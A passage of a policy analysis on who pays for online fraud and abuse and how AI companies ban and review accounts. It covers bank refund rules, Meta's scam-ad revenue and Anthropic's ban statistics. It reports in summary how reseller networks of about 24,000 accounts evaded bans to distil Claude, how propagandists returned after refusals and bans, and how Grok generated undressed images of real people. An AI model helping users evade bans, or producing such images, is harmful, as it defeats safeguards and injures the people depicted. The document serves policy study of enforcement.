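The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that over the first 18 months, firms returned £316 million, or 88% of the money in reimbursable claims. They rejected only 3% of claims for customer carelessness. But the 88% covers only claims that firms accepted as qualifying, about 301,500 out of 438,300. Frontier used a broader measure that includes scams outside the rule, and found that the share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

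Frontier found that the monthly value of APP scams was about 21% lower in the year after the rule making banks pay for fraud took effect than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 40,000 a month to 35,000. The value fell most at firms that previously had the highest rates of fraud.

Firms' own reports fit the formula. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code said its new exposure prompted a review led by the chief executive, and called the refund rule "the main driver behind the investment" that followed. It bought new machine-learning models, began holding risky payments, and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that already refunded most victims changed less, except in their checks on accounts that receive money, where the rule had raised their costs too.

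The regulator had also begun publishing figures on how much fraud the largest banks had and how many victims they refunded. This put banks' reputations at stake without making them pay, and it seems to have achieved little. Most of the people Frontier interviewed mentioned the figures only when prompted, and firms used them mainly to compare themselves with rivals.

There are good reasons to doubt that the refund rule caused the whole 21%. It applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and firms with unusually high fraud might have improved anyway. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report them, so the first year's data miss many of those cases. Some fraudsters also moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Frontier estimated that the rule's benefits exceeded firms' extra costs by £17 million to £29 million a year. When it added scams that victims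 had yet to report and attributed the whole rise in international scams to the rule, the estimate ranged from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain, although Frontier expected that fraud would have grown without the rule.

Critics quoted by Payment Expert (2026), a trade publication, call the system an "expensive refund mechanism" because it does not stop scams at their source. Many APP scams begin on social media, and the platforms pay none of the refunds. The Payment Systems Regulator planned to open a formal consultation on the policy in December 2026.

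### Advertising that pays the platform

A platform that sells advertising to scammers earns money from the fraud while its users lose money. The most detailed evidence of how this affects enforcement comes from internal documents of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described them in November 2025, in the first of several articles reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

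Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Its systems flagged many of the advertisers. But according to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when those systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Meta charged likely scammers below that threshold higher prices in its ad auctions, which was supposed to discourage them.

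Under the formula, a 95% threshold implies that wrongly banning an advertiser costs the company 19 times as much as leaving a scammer alone. Nobody has shown that Meta's staff calculated it that way, but the documents show them comparing fines with revenue. In one, they anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. In another, they noted that the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost.

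Horwitz reported that in the first half of 2025, the team that vets suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Even if the team never blocked an honest advertiser by mistake, that limit would let it cut less than 4% of the $3.5 billion. A better detector could have helped the team choose which ads to remove, but it could not have raised the limit.

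Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, but gave no corrected figure. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. In tests, the higher auction prices had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue. Stone also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The documents include targets for reducing scams, and Meta's ban threshold shows that the company was willing to give up at least some of the income.

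A second article, by Horwitz and Tham, gives better evidence that detection was not the main obstacle. Meta set up a team to deal with ads from China, and within six months the share of its Chinese revenue that came from banned ads fell from 19% to 9%. Meta told the team to pause its work in late 2024 and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide. Whatever the reason for the change, Meta had shown that it could find and remove far more of these ads than it did afterwards.

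Meta also gave its largest Chinese agencies special treatment in its review queue. When an automated system flagged an ad bought through one of them, the ad stayed online until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Any victims of the ad bore the harm of that delay. A bank instead holds a suspicious card payment until the customer replies, so the delay hurts the thief.

Taiwan gave Meta a financial reason to verify advertisers by threatening to fine it $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified one. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. Taiwan's digital ministry says investment-scam ads then fell by 96%, but the ministry had also built its own system for scanning ads and a website for reporting them. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately cut scam ads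 by up to 29%. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue by showing the blocked ads to users in other countries.

Meta (2026) promised in March 2026 that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. When The Record, a cybersecurity news site, asked why the goal was not 100%, Meta replied that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach".

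Several lawsuits could make inaction more expensive for Meta. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state is seeking penalties as well as Meta's profits from the ads. Santa Clara County in California and the Consumer Federation of America had already sued. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) describes a dispute over whether Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for most of what their users post, also covers scam ads. In a court filing quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), Meta argued that its terms of service never promised "the impossible task" of shielding every user from misleading content.

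European lawmakers want to shift some of the cost of fraud to platforms. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* describes an agreement under which a platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it would owe money to banks that refund the victims. A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December 2026, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the final vote. The rules would apply 21 months after they enter into force.

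### What AI companies gain and lose

No AI company appears to have published how certain it must be before it bans someone, or what it thinks a wrongful ban costs, and nobody has leaked documents like Meta's. Some facts about these companies' finances and practices are public, but their effect on bans mostly has to be inferred.

AI companies earn most of their money from subscriptions and from their APIs, which let other businesses build AI models into their products. The financial-data company PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that business customers provide 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and that more than 1,000 of them pay over $1 million a year. One such customer pays as much as about 4,200 people on $20-a-month subscriptions. A single API account can also carry messages from thousands of people, so a ban aimed at one of them may cut off the rest. This suggests that companies demand more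 certainty before banning a large business than an individual, but there is no public evidence that they do.

A scammer who spends heavily on ads is a valuable customer for Meta, but one with a $20 subscription brings an AI company very little, and one with a free account uses computing time that the company has to pay for. So the revenue from most individual accounts is probably too small to explain a failure to ban them. The more likely problem is that the harm falls on someone else, so the company has little reason to pay for the review.

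Anthropic reversed about 42,000 wrongful bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. Security researchers and developers are probably at particular risk of being wrongly banned, because testing a program for weaknesses can look like an attack. Their employers may also be customers or considering becoming customers. This would make AI companies more cautious about banning them, but the size of the effect is unknown.

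Reputation matters to AI companies as well. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its share sale lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors. The filing does not show that this concern affects which accounts the company bans. The British experience suggests that reputation alone may be a weak incentive, although a murder planned with a chatbot attracts far more attention than a table of banks' refund rates. Reputation probably matters most when journalists can trace the harm to a particular company. Someone who loses money to a scam email may never learn that an AI wrote it, so companies are likely to act on weaker evidence of violence than of fraud.

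What a company knew may also affect its legal liability. If a user hurts someone after a reviewer has read the conversation and done nothing, the victim's lawyers can use the review as evidence. This should make companies more willing to act on confirmed cases. But it may make them less willing to review flags, since a flag that nobody opened is weaker evidence of knowledge than one that a reviewer read and dismissed. Europe's planned rule for platforms could discourage review in the same way, because liability begins when the platform learns of the fraud. Both effects on AI companies are inferences from how such liability works, and there is no public record of a company reviewing less for this reason.

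Companies can also benefit from visible enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about hackers, propagandists and others whose accounts they have closed. These reports help other companies recognise the same attackers, and they also make the publisher look vigilant. If publicity is part of the motive, investigators will tend to spend more time on cases that make a good story, such as a foreign spying campaign, and less on common ones, such as romance scams. This effect on staff time is an inference.

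### Reasons to ban too readily

The formula can also produce too many bans, because a company does not bear all the harm from a wrongful one. A freelancer who loses access to years of saved work may lose far more than the company loses in fees. Suppose a wrongful ban and a missed misuser each do $1,000 of harm in total. Someone who counted all of that harm would ban an account once the probability of misuse reached 50%. A company that bears half the harm from misuse but only a twentieth of the harm from wrongful bans would ban at 50 / 550, or about 9%. If it bore a tenth of each, its threshold would be 50% again. Predicting whether a company will ban too many accounts or too few therefore requires knowing how much of the harm from wrongful bans falls on outsiders, as well as how much of the harm from misuse does.

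When banks have stronger incentives to act, their actions can also affect legitimate customers. Frontier found that stronger controls had made some legitimate payments slower or more difficult, but found little evidence of serious harm to customers. Banks have also long sent the authorities defensive reports about customers who probably did nothing wrong, because they can be penalised for missing a report but rarely are for filing an unnecessary one.

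AI companies have similar reasons to be strict. They lose almost no money by banning a free user, while one user who goes on to commit a massacre could bring lawsuits, hearings and new laws. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, which makes a general reluctance to ban unlikely. But that total covers every kind of rule violation, including use from countries where the service is not available, so it is weak evidence of how the company treats suspected fraud or violence.

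A high threshold can also be the right choice for everyone. Suppose 100 accounts each have an 80% chance of misuse. Banning them all would cut off about 80 misusers and 20 innocent people, while requiring 95% certainty would leave all 100 alone. If the suspected offence is sending spam, protecting the 20 innocent people may justify leaving the misusers alone. If it is preparing an attack, leaving the misusers alone would be indefensible, but a ban might not stop them. Reporting all 100 accounts to the police might, but it could also bring armed officers to the homes of the 20 innocent people.

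## What banning an account achieves

A ban closes an account, but the person behind it may open another or switch to a different company's model. How much misuse a ban prevents therefore depends on whether the user comes back, how soon, and how long the company takes to notice.

### From closure to appeal

After a ban, the user can no longer send prompts, and any software that runs on the account stops getting answers. Some access may remain. For example, users banned by Anthropic for breaking its usage policy can still log in to download their data, delete the account or fill out an appeal form.

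The company may then look for other accounts controlled by the same person or group. It can compare payment details, phone numbers, devices and internet addresses, and check whether several accounts send nearly identical requests at the same times. Like other flags, these links are sometimes wrong, because families share computers, colleagues share company cards, and phone companies give old numbers to new customers. A company that automatically closes every linked account will therefore ban some people who only share a computer or card with an offender. Requiring several matches reduces these mistakes but lets more offenders keep their spare accounts.

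The same details can help the company block *ban evasion*, in which a banned user returns through a new or borrowed account. This does not always work. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first.

If the user appeals, the company's staff reconsider the ban and may restore the account. Outsiders can rarely check these decisions. In the European Union, social media users can take a dispute to an independent body such as the Appeals Centre. But according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms fail to supply the content it needs in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts.

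### What a count of bans leaves out

Anthropic publishes totals of bans and appeals every six months. The latest are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the earlier ones come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and two previous editions of the same page, dated August 2025 and January 2026. The appeal figures below for the second half of 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts, which copied them from Anthropic's page.

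| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold in the last period, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain either increase. It may have faced a wave of automated sign-ups, enforced its country restrictions more strictly, or had more users. The higher success rate of appeals suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes, became more willing to correct them, or both.

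The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.4% of the bans in that period. If the bans that were not appealed were wrong as often as those that were, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts, or nearly 11% of the total. The true rate is probably much closer to 0.4%, because someone who has lost a batch of fake accounts has little reason to appeal. But some innocent users don't appeal either, so the number of reversals is a poor measure of mistakes.

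OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports but none for bans or appeals. OpenAI files separate figures under EU law, but they can't be compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings as suspensions and may record several actions against a single piece of content. The European Commission reports that online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed, but those decisions include removed and hidden posts as well as closed accounts.

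Even a perfectly accurate count of bans would reveal little about how much misuse they prevented. Suppose 1,000 offenders use a service, and the company bans each account after 30 days. After every ban, there is an 80% chance that the offender opens a new account. Each offender then goes through 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 accounts on average and misuses the service for 150 days. The company could improve on this by banning accounts sooner or by keeping more offenders out:

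| Chance of return | Days until each ban | Total bans | Days of misuse per offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 5,000 | 150 |
| 80% | 15 | 5,000 | 75 |
| 40% | 30 | 1,667 | 50 |

If a company takes half as long to ban each account, misuse halves but the number of bans stays the same. If it instead halves the chance that a banned offender returns, misuse and reported bans both fall by two thirds, and the company may look more lenient. To interpret the number of bans reported, an outsider would need to know how many offenders there are, how many return, and how long each account lasts.

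How quickly a company bans an account also affects whether it is worthwhile for the user to return. If a new account costs a scammer $30 to set up and brings in $10 a day, an account that lasts 30 days makes a profit of $270, while one that lasts two days loses $10. Fast bans can therefore drive out people who misuse a service for money, even if the company never learns who they are. A government that pays for propaganda does not need each account to make a profit, so it may keep coming back.

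### Networks built to survive bans

The largest published case of ban evasion on an AI service involves commercial rivals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

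The developers obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account. That is few enough that any one account could look like a busy but ordinary customer's. Anthropic traced the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, including shared payment methods and synchronised timing among those it attributed to DeepSeek. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

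Bans did not stop these developers from getting a great deal of material, though they may have made it slower and more expensive. Anthropic did not report how long the accounts lasted or what the replacements cost. The figures are also Anthropic's own, about its competitors, and it used them to argue for US export controls that it already supported. According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

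### What propagandists and scammers did next

OpenAI's case reports describe smaller operations and sometimes record what happened after a ban. The clearest example is a Russian propaganda campaign it calls "Stop News". OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) explains that the company banned the campaign's accounts in 2024 after following up clues in a threat report by Meta. The operators returned and were banned again, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). They were still filling the same fake news websites, but they made far fewer images with ChatGPT. They also used it to write scripts and prompts for videos that they apparently produced with other companies' AI tools.

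The campaign's main account on X had only 172 followers by August 2025, but the first bans probably had little to do with that. OpenAI concluded that it had overestimated the campaign's reach in 2024, because some apparent partnerships with British websites were probably fake.

Another operation went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister. About two weeks after the refusal, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that the user's wider propaganda effort used Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, run on its own computers. The Takaichi posts that OpenAI found had almost no audience, and the user reported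 that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

OpenAI eventually banned the user. If it had done so right after the refusal, it would not have seen the progress report, which also led investigators to attacks on Chinese dissidents. An immediate ban can therefore deprive a company of information about an operation that will continue anyway. Waiting is much harder to justify when the user is defrauding people or preparing violence, because people can be harmed while the company investigates.

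In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that OpenAI considers the core of a Russian influence operation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the institute's website was still online after the bans. Someone was also maintaining it, since the site named one of the real authors of an article on migration soon after OpenAI pointed out that it had credited the wrong person. The bans took away a writing tool, but OpenAI had no power over the website or the operation's Telegram channels, which had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each.

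Scam networks also depend on much more than a chatbot. One Cambodian network advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men on social media, moved them to Telegram, and took their money through bank transfers and payment apps. OpenAI banned the network's accounts and estimated that it was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. A second Cambodian network ran investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) that it had banned the accounts, shared information with other companies and the authorities, and made it harder for the group to return. It did not report whether either network came back. Some of the people using the accounts may have been trafficked, in which case a ban would affect forced workers before it affected their bosses.

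These cases cannot show how often banned operators return. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and it learns of a return only if it recognises the operator. Its records therefore do not distinguish operators who came back unnoticed from those who gave up.

### Police takedowns of attack services

Researchers have better measurements for a different online crime, the denial-of-service attack, which knocks a victim offline by flooding the victim's internet connection with traffic. Websites called *booters* carry out these attacks for customers, typically charging $10 to $20 a month. Police have repeatedly seized booters' web addresses, and researchers can count attacks before and after each seizure because many attacks pass through decoy machines set up to record them.

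*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared the weekly number of attacks with the number expected from the long-term trend and the time of year. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied similar methods to later seizures and combined four sets of attack data.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
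| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | up to 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | no clear effect | – | Vu and colleagues |

A 32% fall for ten weeks prevents about as many attacks as normally take place in three weeks. That is worthwhile, but it is only about 6% of a year's attacks. The estimates may also be too high, because attacks often drop around Christmas, when two of these operations took place. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their December 2022 figure as an upper limit.

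Many of the seized services returned quickly. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that after the 2018 seizures, one service switched to a spare web address and was among the million most visited sites within three days. In December 2022, police seized 48 services, and 25 of them came back, half of those within 19 hours. In May 2023, police seized 11 services, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back.

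The sites that returned after the first wave of takedowns drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had. The number of attacks recovered anyway, perhaps because new services opened or customers found other ways to attack. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may mainly drive out less committed operators, which would explain why the second wave had so little effect on those who remained.

The closure of the forum section had the longest effect, although police seized nothing. The owner shut it after a phone call with an FBI agent, and customers then found it harder to find a booter and compare services. An AI company's ban is more like PayPal's closure of accounts linked to booters, for which Collier and colleagues cite earlier research. At vDOS, a large booter, only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police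 arrested its operators.

The comparison with AI has limits. A seizure closes a service to all its customers, whereas an AI company's ban removes one customer from a service that stays open. Some of the police operations also included arrests, which may have frightened people who would have ignored a closed account. But AI companies can ban thousands of accounts a day without a court order, and the PayPal result suggests that many casual offenders will not go to much trouble to replace what they have lost.

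### Delay or displacement

A banned user may move to another AI service or model, which criminologists call *displacement*. If the user moves to a rival company, that company can also flag and ban them. But the user may instead choose an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. No company then sees what the user types, and there is no account to close.

Switching to an open-weight model evidently has drawbacks. If it had none, bans would be almost pointless. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups, probably based in China, that had been using ChatGPT to write propaganda about American technology policy. They got around OpenAI's block on users in China to do it, even though capable Chinese models were freely available. OpenAI could not tell why. The groups may have found ChatGPT better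 or more convenient, or been used to it.

How much harm a ban prevents also depends on what the offender lacks. OpenAI's February report describes a user with links to a Russian propaganda network who had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt. On X, one of the posts drew more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another drew 57 views from an account with 827. The operation's success depended on its audience, and an older or weaker model could have written the posts. Losing ChatGPT would probably have delayed it by a few days. A ban should matter more to someone who needs the strongest available model, such as a hacker attempting an attack that weaker models cannot carry out.

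Bans are most useful against casual offenders and people who need a model's full ability, and least useful against well-funded groups doing simple work. Banning these groups is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and forces them to spend time rebuilding. But neither the company nor anyone who reads its ban count should assume that a ban has ended the operation.

### Identity checks

A company could make bans harder to evade by asking users to prove who they are, so that a ban would apply to the person as well as the account. After discovering the copying campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people had exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

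Checking every user's identification would shut out far more honest people than checking only flagged accounts. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a service's 10 million accounts belonged to misusers. If 1% of honest users lack an accepted document or refuse to hand one over, a universal check would shut out about 100,000 honest people. Checking only the 100,890 accounts that the detector flagged would shut out about 1,000 and still reach 900 of the misusers. Like other mild penalties, a request for identification also needs less evidence than a ban.

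Identity checks also reduce privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and violent partners, and many would be less candid if the company kept a copy of their passport alongside the conversation. A leak would expose both. The checks also make wrongful bans more severe. Today, someone banned by mistake can often open another account, which is ban evasion but does no harm. If the ban applied to the person instead of the account, an appeal would be the only way to regain access, and the company would need enough staff to answer appeals quickly.

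Checks on a few risky kinds of access, and on new accounts that resemble banned ones, therefore seem easier to justify than checks on everybody. They will not stop a reseller who persuades real people to register, but they raise the price of each replacement account. In the scammer's calculation above, that price determines how quickly a ban has to come.

### Sharing information between companies

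Companies can also warn one another. OpenAI's investigation of the second Cambodian network began with a lead from WhatsApp, and its first investigation of "Stop News" began with Meta's published findings. Anthropic confirmed who was behind some of the copying campaigns because other companies had seen the same groups on their own services. Anthropic now shares technical clues with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Each company sees only part of an operation that uses several services, so a shared clue may reveal accounts that none of them would have flagged alone. Sharing also makes it harder for banned users to move to another service, at least among the companies that take part.

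When companies share bans, they also spread mistaken ones. If other AI companies had automatically copied Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026, the people behind those 42,000 reversals could have lost access to several services. A successful appeal to Anthropic would have restored access only to Anthropic's service, unless the companies also shared corrections. Users might not know which company had banned them first.

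The risk is smaller when companies exchange details of an operation, such as its websites or the pattern of its requests, rather than lists of people. It is also smaller when the recipient treats a warning as a reason to investigate, as OpenAI did with WhatsApp's lead, because the second company can then clear a user whom the first wrongly suspected. But each investigation takes staff time, so companies that share more warnings will also need more people to investigate them.

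## What happens when users and victims report abuse

Some cases begin when a person reports abuse rather than when a classifier flags it. A woman may find a fake nude picture of herself online, or a man may realise that the investment adviser he has been paying does not exist. These victims know things that an automated system cannot work out from an image or a message. The woman, for example, knows that she is the person in the picture and that she never agreed to it.

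A victim who reports an AI-generated picture of herself usually doesn't know which AI system made it or who was using the system. When an AI company flags a request, it can see the account and the prompt, but it cannot tell from these whether the person in the photo consented or where the user posted the result.

People outside the company can report only the harm they can see. If a user plans a shooting in a private chat and tells nobody else, no victim can report it in time, so the company has to rely on its own flags.

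### Following one deepfake

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to turn a former classmate's holiday photo into a nude and posts it on a forum under a false name. She finds it and writes to the forum, which can delete its copy and look up the account that posted it, although the person who posted the picture may not have made it. If the picture has spread to three other sites, she has to write to those too.

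The AI company cannot delete anything from the forum. It may be able to identify the maker, but only if it has kept the image or the prompt and can match the posted picture to it. Cropping or compressing a file changes its digital fingerprint, so the company may need software that recognises near-copies. The woman also has to guess which company to ask. If the man used an open-weight model on his own computer, no company has a record of what he did.

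| | Can it remove the picture? | Can it identify the maker? | Whom can it punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Yes, from its own site | Only the account that posted it | The poster, with a ban |
| AI company | No, unless it also hosts the picture | Yes, if its records match | The maker, with a ban |
| Regulator | Not directly | Rarely | The forum, with a fine |
| Police and courts | Sometimes, by court order | Yes, by demanding records | The maker, by prosecution |

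The regulator's powers may not extend to the AI company. Ofcom (2026), the UK's media regulator, explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers AI images that people share with other users. The Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet, though it does require services to keep children from accessing pornographic ones. Ofcom could therefore investigate how the forum handled the woman's report, but probably not why the chatbot generated an image of her undressed. The police could pursue the man, because creating or requesting such an image has been a crime in the UK since 6 February 2026.

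### What reporters hear back

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a service that hosts content to confirm that it received a report of illegal content and to tell the sender what it decided "without undue delay". The law sets no fixed deadline.

Large platforms often fall short of their duty to reply promptly to people who report abuse. The accounting firm KPMG compared the 2024–25 results of the independent compliance audits that these platforms must pay for. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of their reports, more than on any other.

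OpenAI says it aims to review reports "as quickly as possible" and tells the sender about any penalty "as appropriate". In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the company's EU reporting form. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, got ChatGPT to produce harmful material about suicide and eating disorders, and reported the 20 worst answers. OpenAI replied only once within two weeks, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The reply came after seven days and did not identify which report it was answering.

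The test was small, and OpenAI may have grouped the reports together because they all came from one account on one day. Harmful advice is not always illegal, so the DSA's right to an answer may not have applied to every report. A reviewer could have read all 20 reports without replying, but a real teenager in the same position would not have known whether anyone had read them.

OpenAI also has to publish yearly figures on notices from EU users. For 2025, it put the totals for notices received and acted on in spreadsheets separate from the report's cover letter. According to the letter, EU governments sent OpenAI no formal orders that year to remove content or hand over information. The letter also describes how OpenAI compiled the spreadsheets, and two of the company's choices make them easy to misread.

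OpenAI sorts notices by what the sender alleged, even if its reviewers found a different violation or none. A count of child safety notices therefore measures complaints rather than confirmed cases.

Second, OpenAI calculates the typical response time for a broad category by taking the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory contains. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 notices with a median of 100 hours, and two others have five notices each, with medians of one hour and two hours. OpenAI would publish a figure of two hours for the whole category, although about half of the senders waited 100 hours or more.

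Some companies' reports are easier to use. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, states how many EU notices it received and how many it acted on. It also separates illegal posts from those that only broke its own rules. For an AI company, a reader would also want to know how many senders got an answer and how many notices were still unread at the end of the year. OpenAI's letter gives neither figure.

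Outside scrutiny of OpenAI should increase. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that on 31 August the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Services in this class face yearly audits like those KPMG compared. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026).

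A company can also discourage reports by making them hard to send. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), even users who spotted the scams lacked adequate tools to report them. The Commission wants Meta to let people report many ads at once and to train its reviewers better. The finding could lead to a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover, but Meta can still contest it.

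### The 48-hour rule

Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to give victims a way to request the removal of intimate images shared without their consent. According to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026), a platform must remove the image and any identical copies it knows of within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers AI-generated pictures of real people as well as photographs.

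The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule applies mainly to websites and apps that primarily provide a forum for users' content, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The rule would probably not cover a chatbot that shows a picture only to the person who asked for it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the deadline. It can seek up to $53,088 per violation, and it advises platforms to number every request so that victims can track it (FTC, 2026). A victim who has waited 48 hours without result can complain on a dedicated website, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) describes.

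In May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools remove clothes from people in photographs. It told them that they appeared to have no process for removal requests, but noted that it had not formally determined that anyone had broken the law. As of early December, the FTC did not appear to have announced a fine under the removal rule or published how often platforms meet the deadline, so it is too early to tell whether the rule has made removals faster.

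The law's 48-hour limit starts when the victim requests removal, so a picture can stay online much longer even if the platform complies. If she finds and reports it ten days after someone posts it, and the platform takes the full two days, it will have been online for 12 days. Cutting the platform's time to one day would shorten that by only 8%. Software that finds copies before she does would save more time.

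A separate part of the Act punishes the people who share the images, but a platform can meet its removal deadline every time without helping anyone find them. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler received 15 years in prison for crimes that involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims.

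Some early evidence about deadlines comes from Britain, though it concerns a different kind of content. Groups such as Tell MAMA, which records anti-Muslim abuse, gave the regulator Ofcom evidence that illegal hate and terrorist posts were staying online (Ofcom, 2026). In May, the social network X promised to review British users' reports of such posts within 24 hours on average, and 85% of them within 48 hours, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026).

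X met the targets in its first quarterly report, but The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom still had serious concerns about how effectively X removed illegal posts. A quick review meets a speed target even if it wrongly dismisses the report. A target for average speed can also hide long waits. If 85% of reviews take ten hours, the other 15% can take more than four days each without pushing the average above 24 hours.

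### The Grok images

In late 2025, X users found that they could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress the person in it. Grok posted the results publicly. X and xAI belonged to the same group, which ran the AI system, hosted the pictures and held the accounts of the people who had asked for them. The group therefore had none of the tracing problems in the classmate example.

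Outsiders could also measure the abuse. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a CCDH estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

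X first responded by warning users at the start of January that people who prompted illegal images would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to a BBC report reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, and the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had done so by 7 January.

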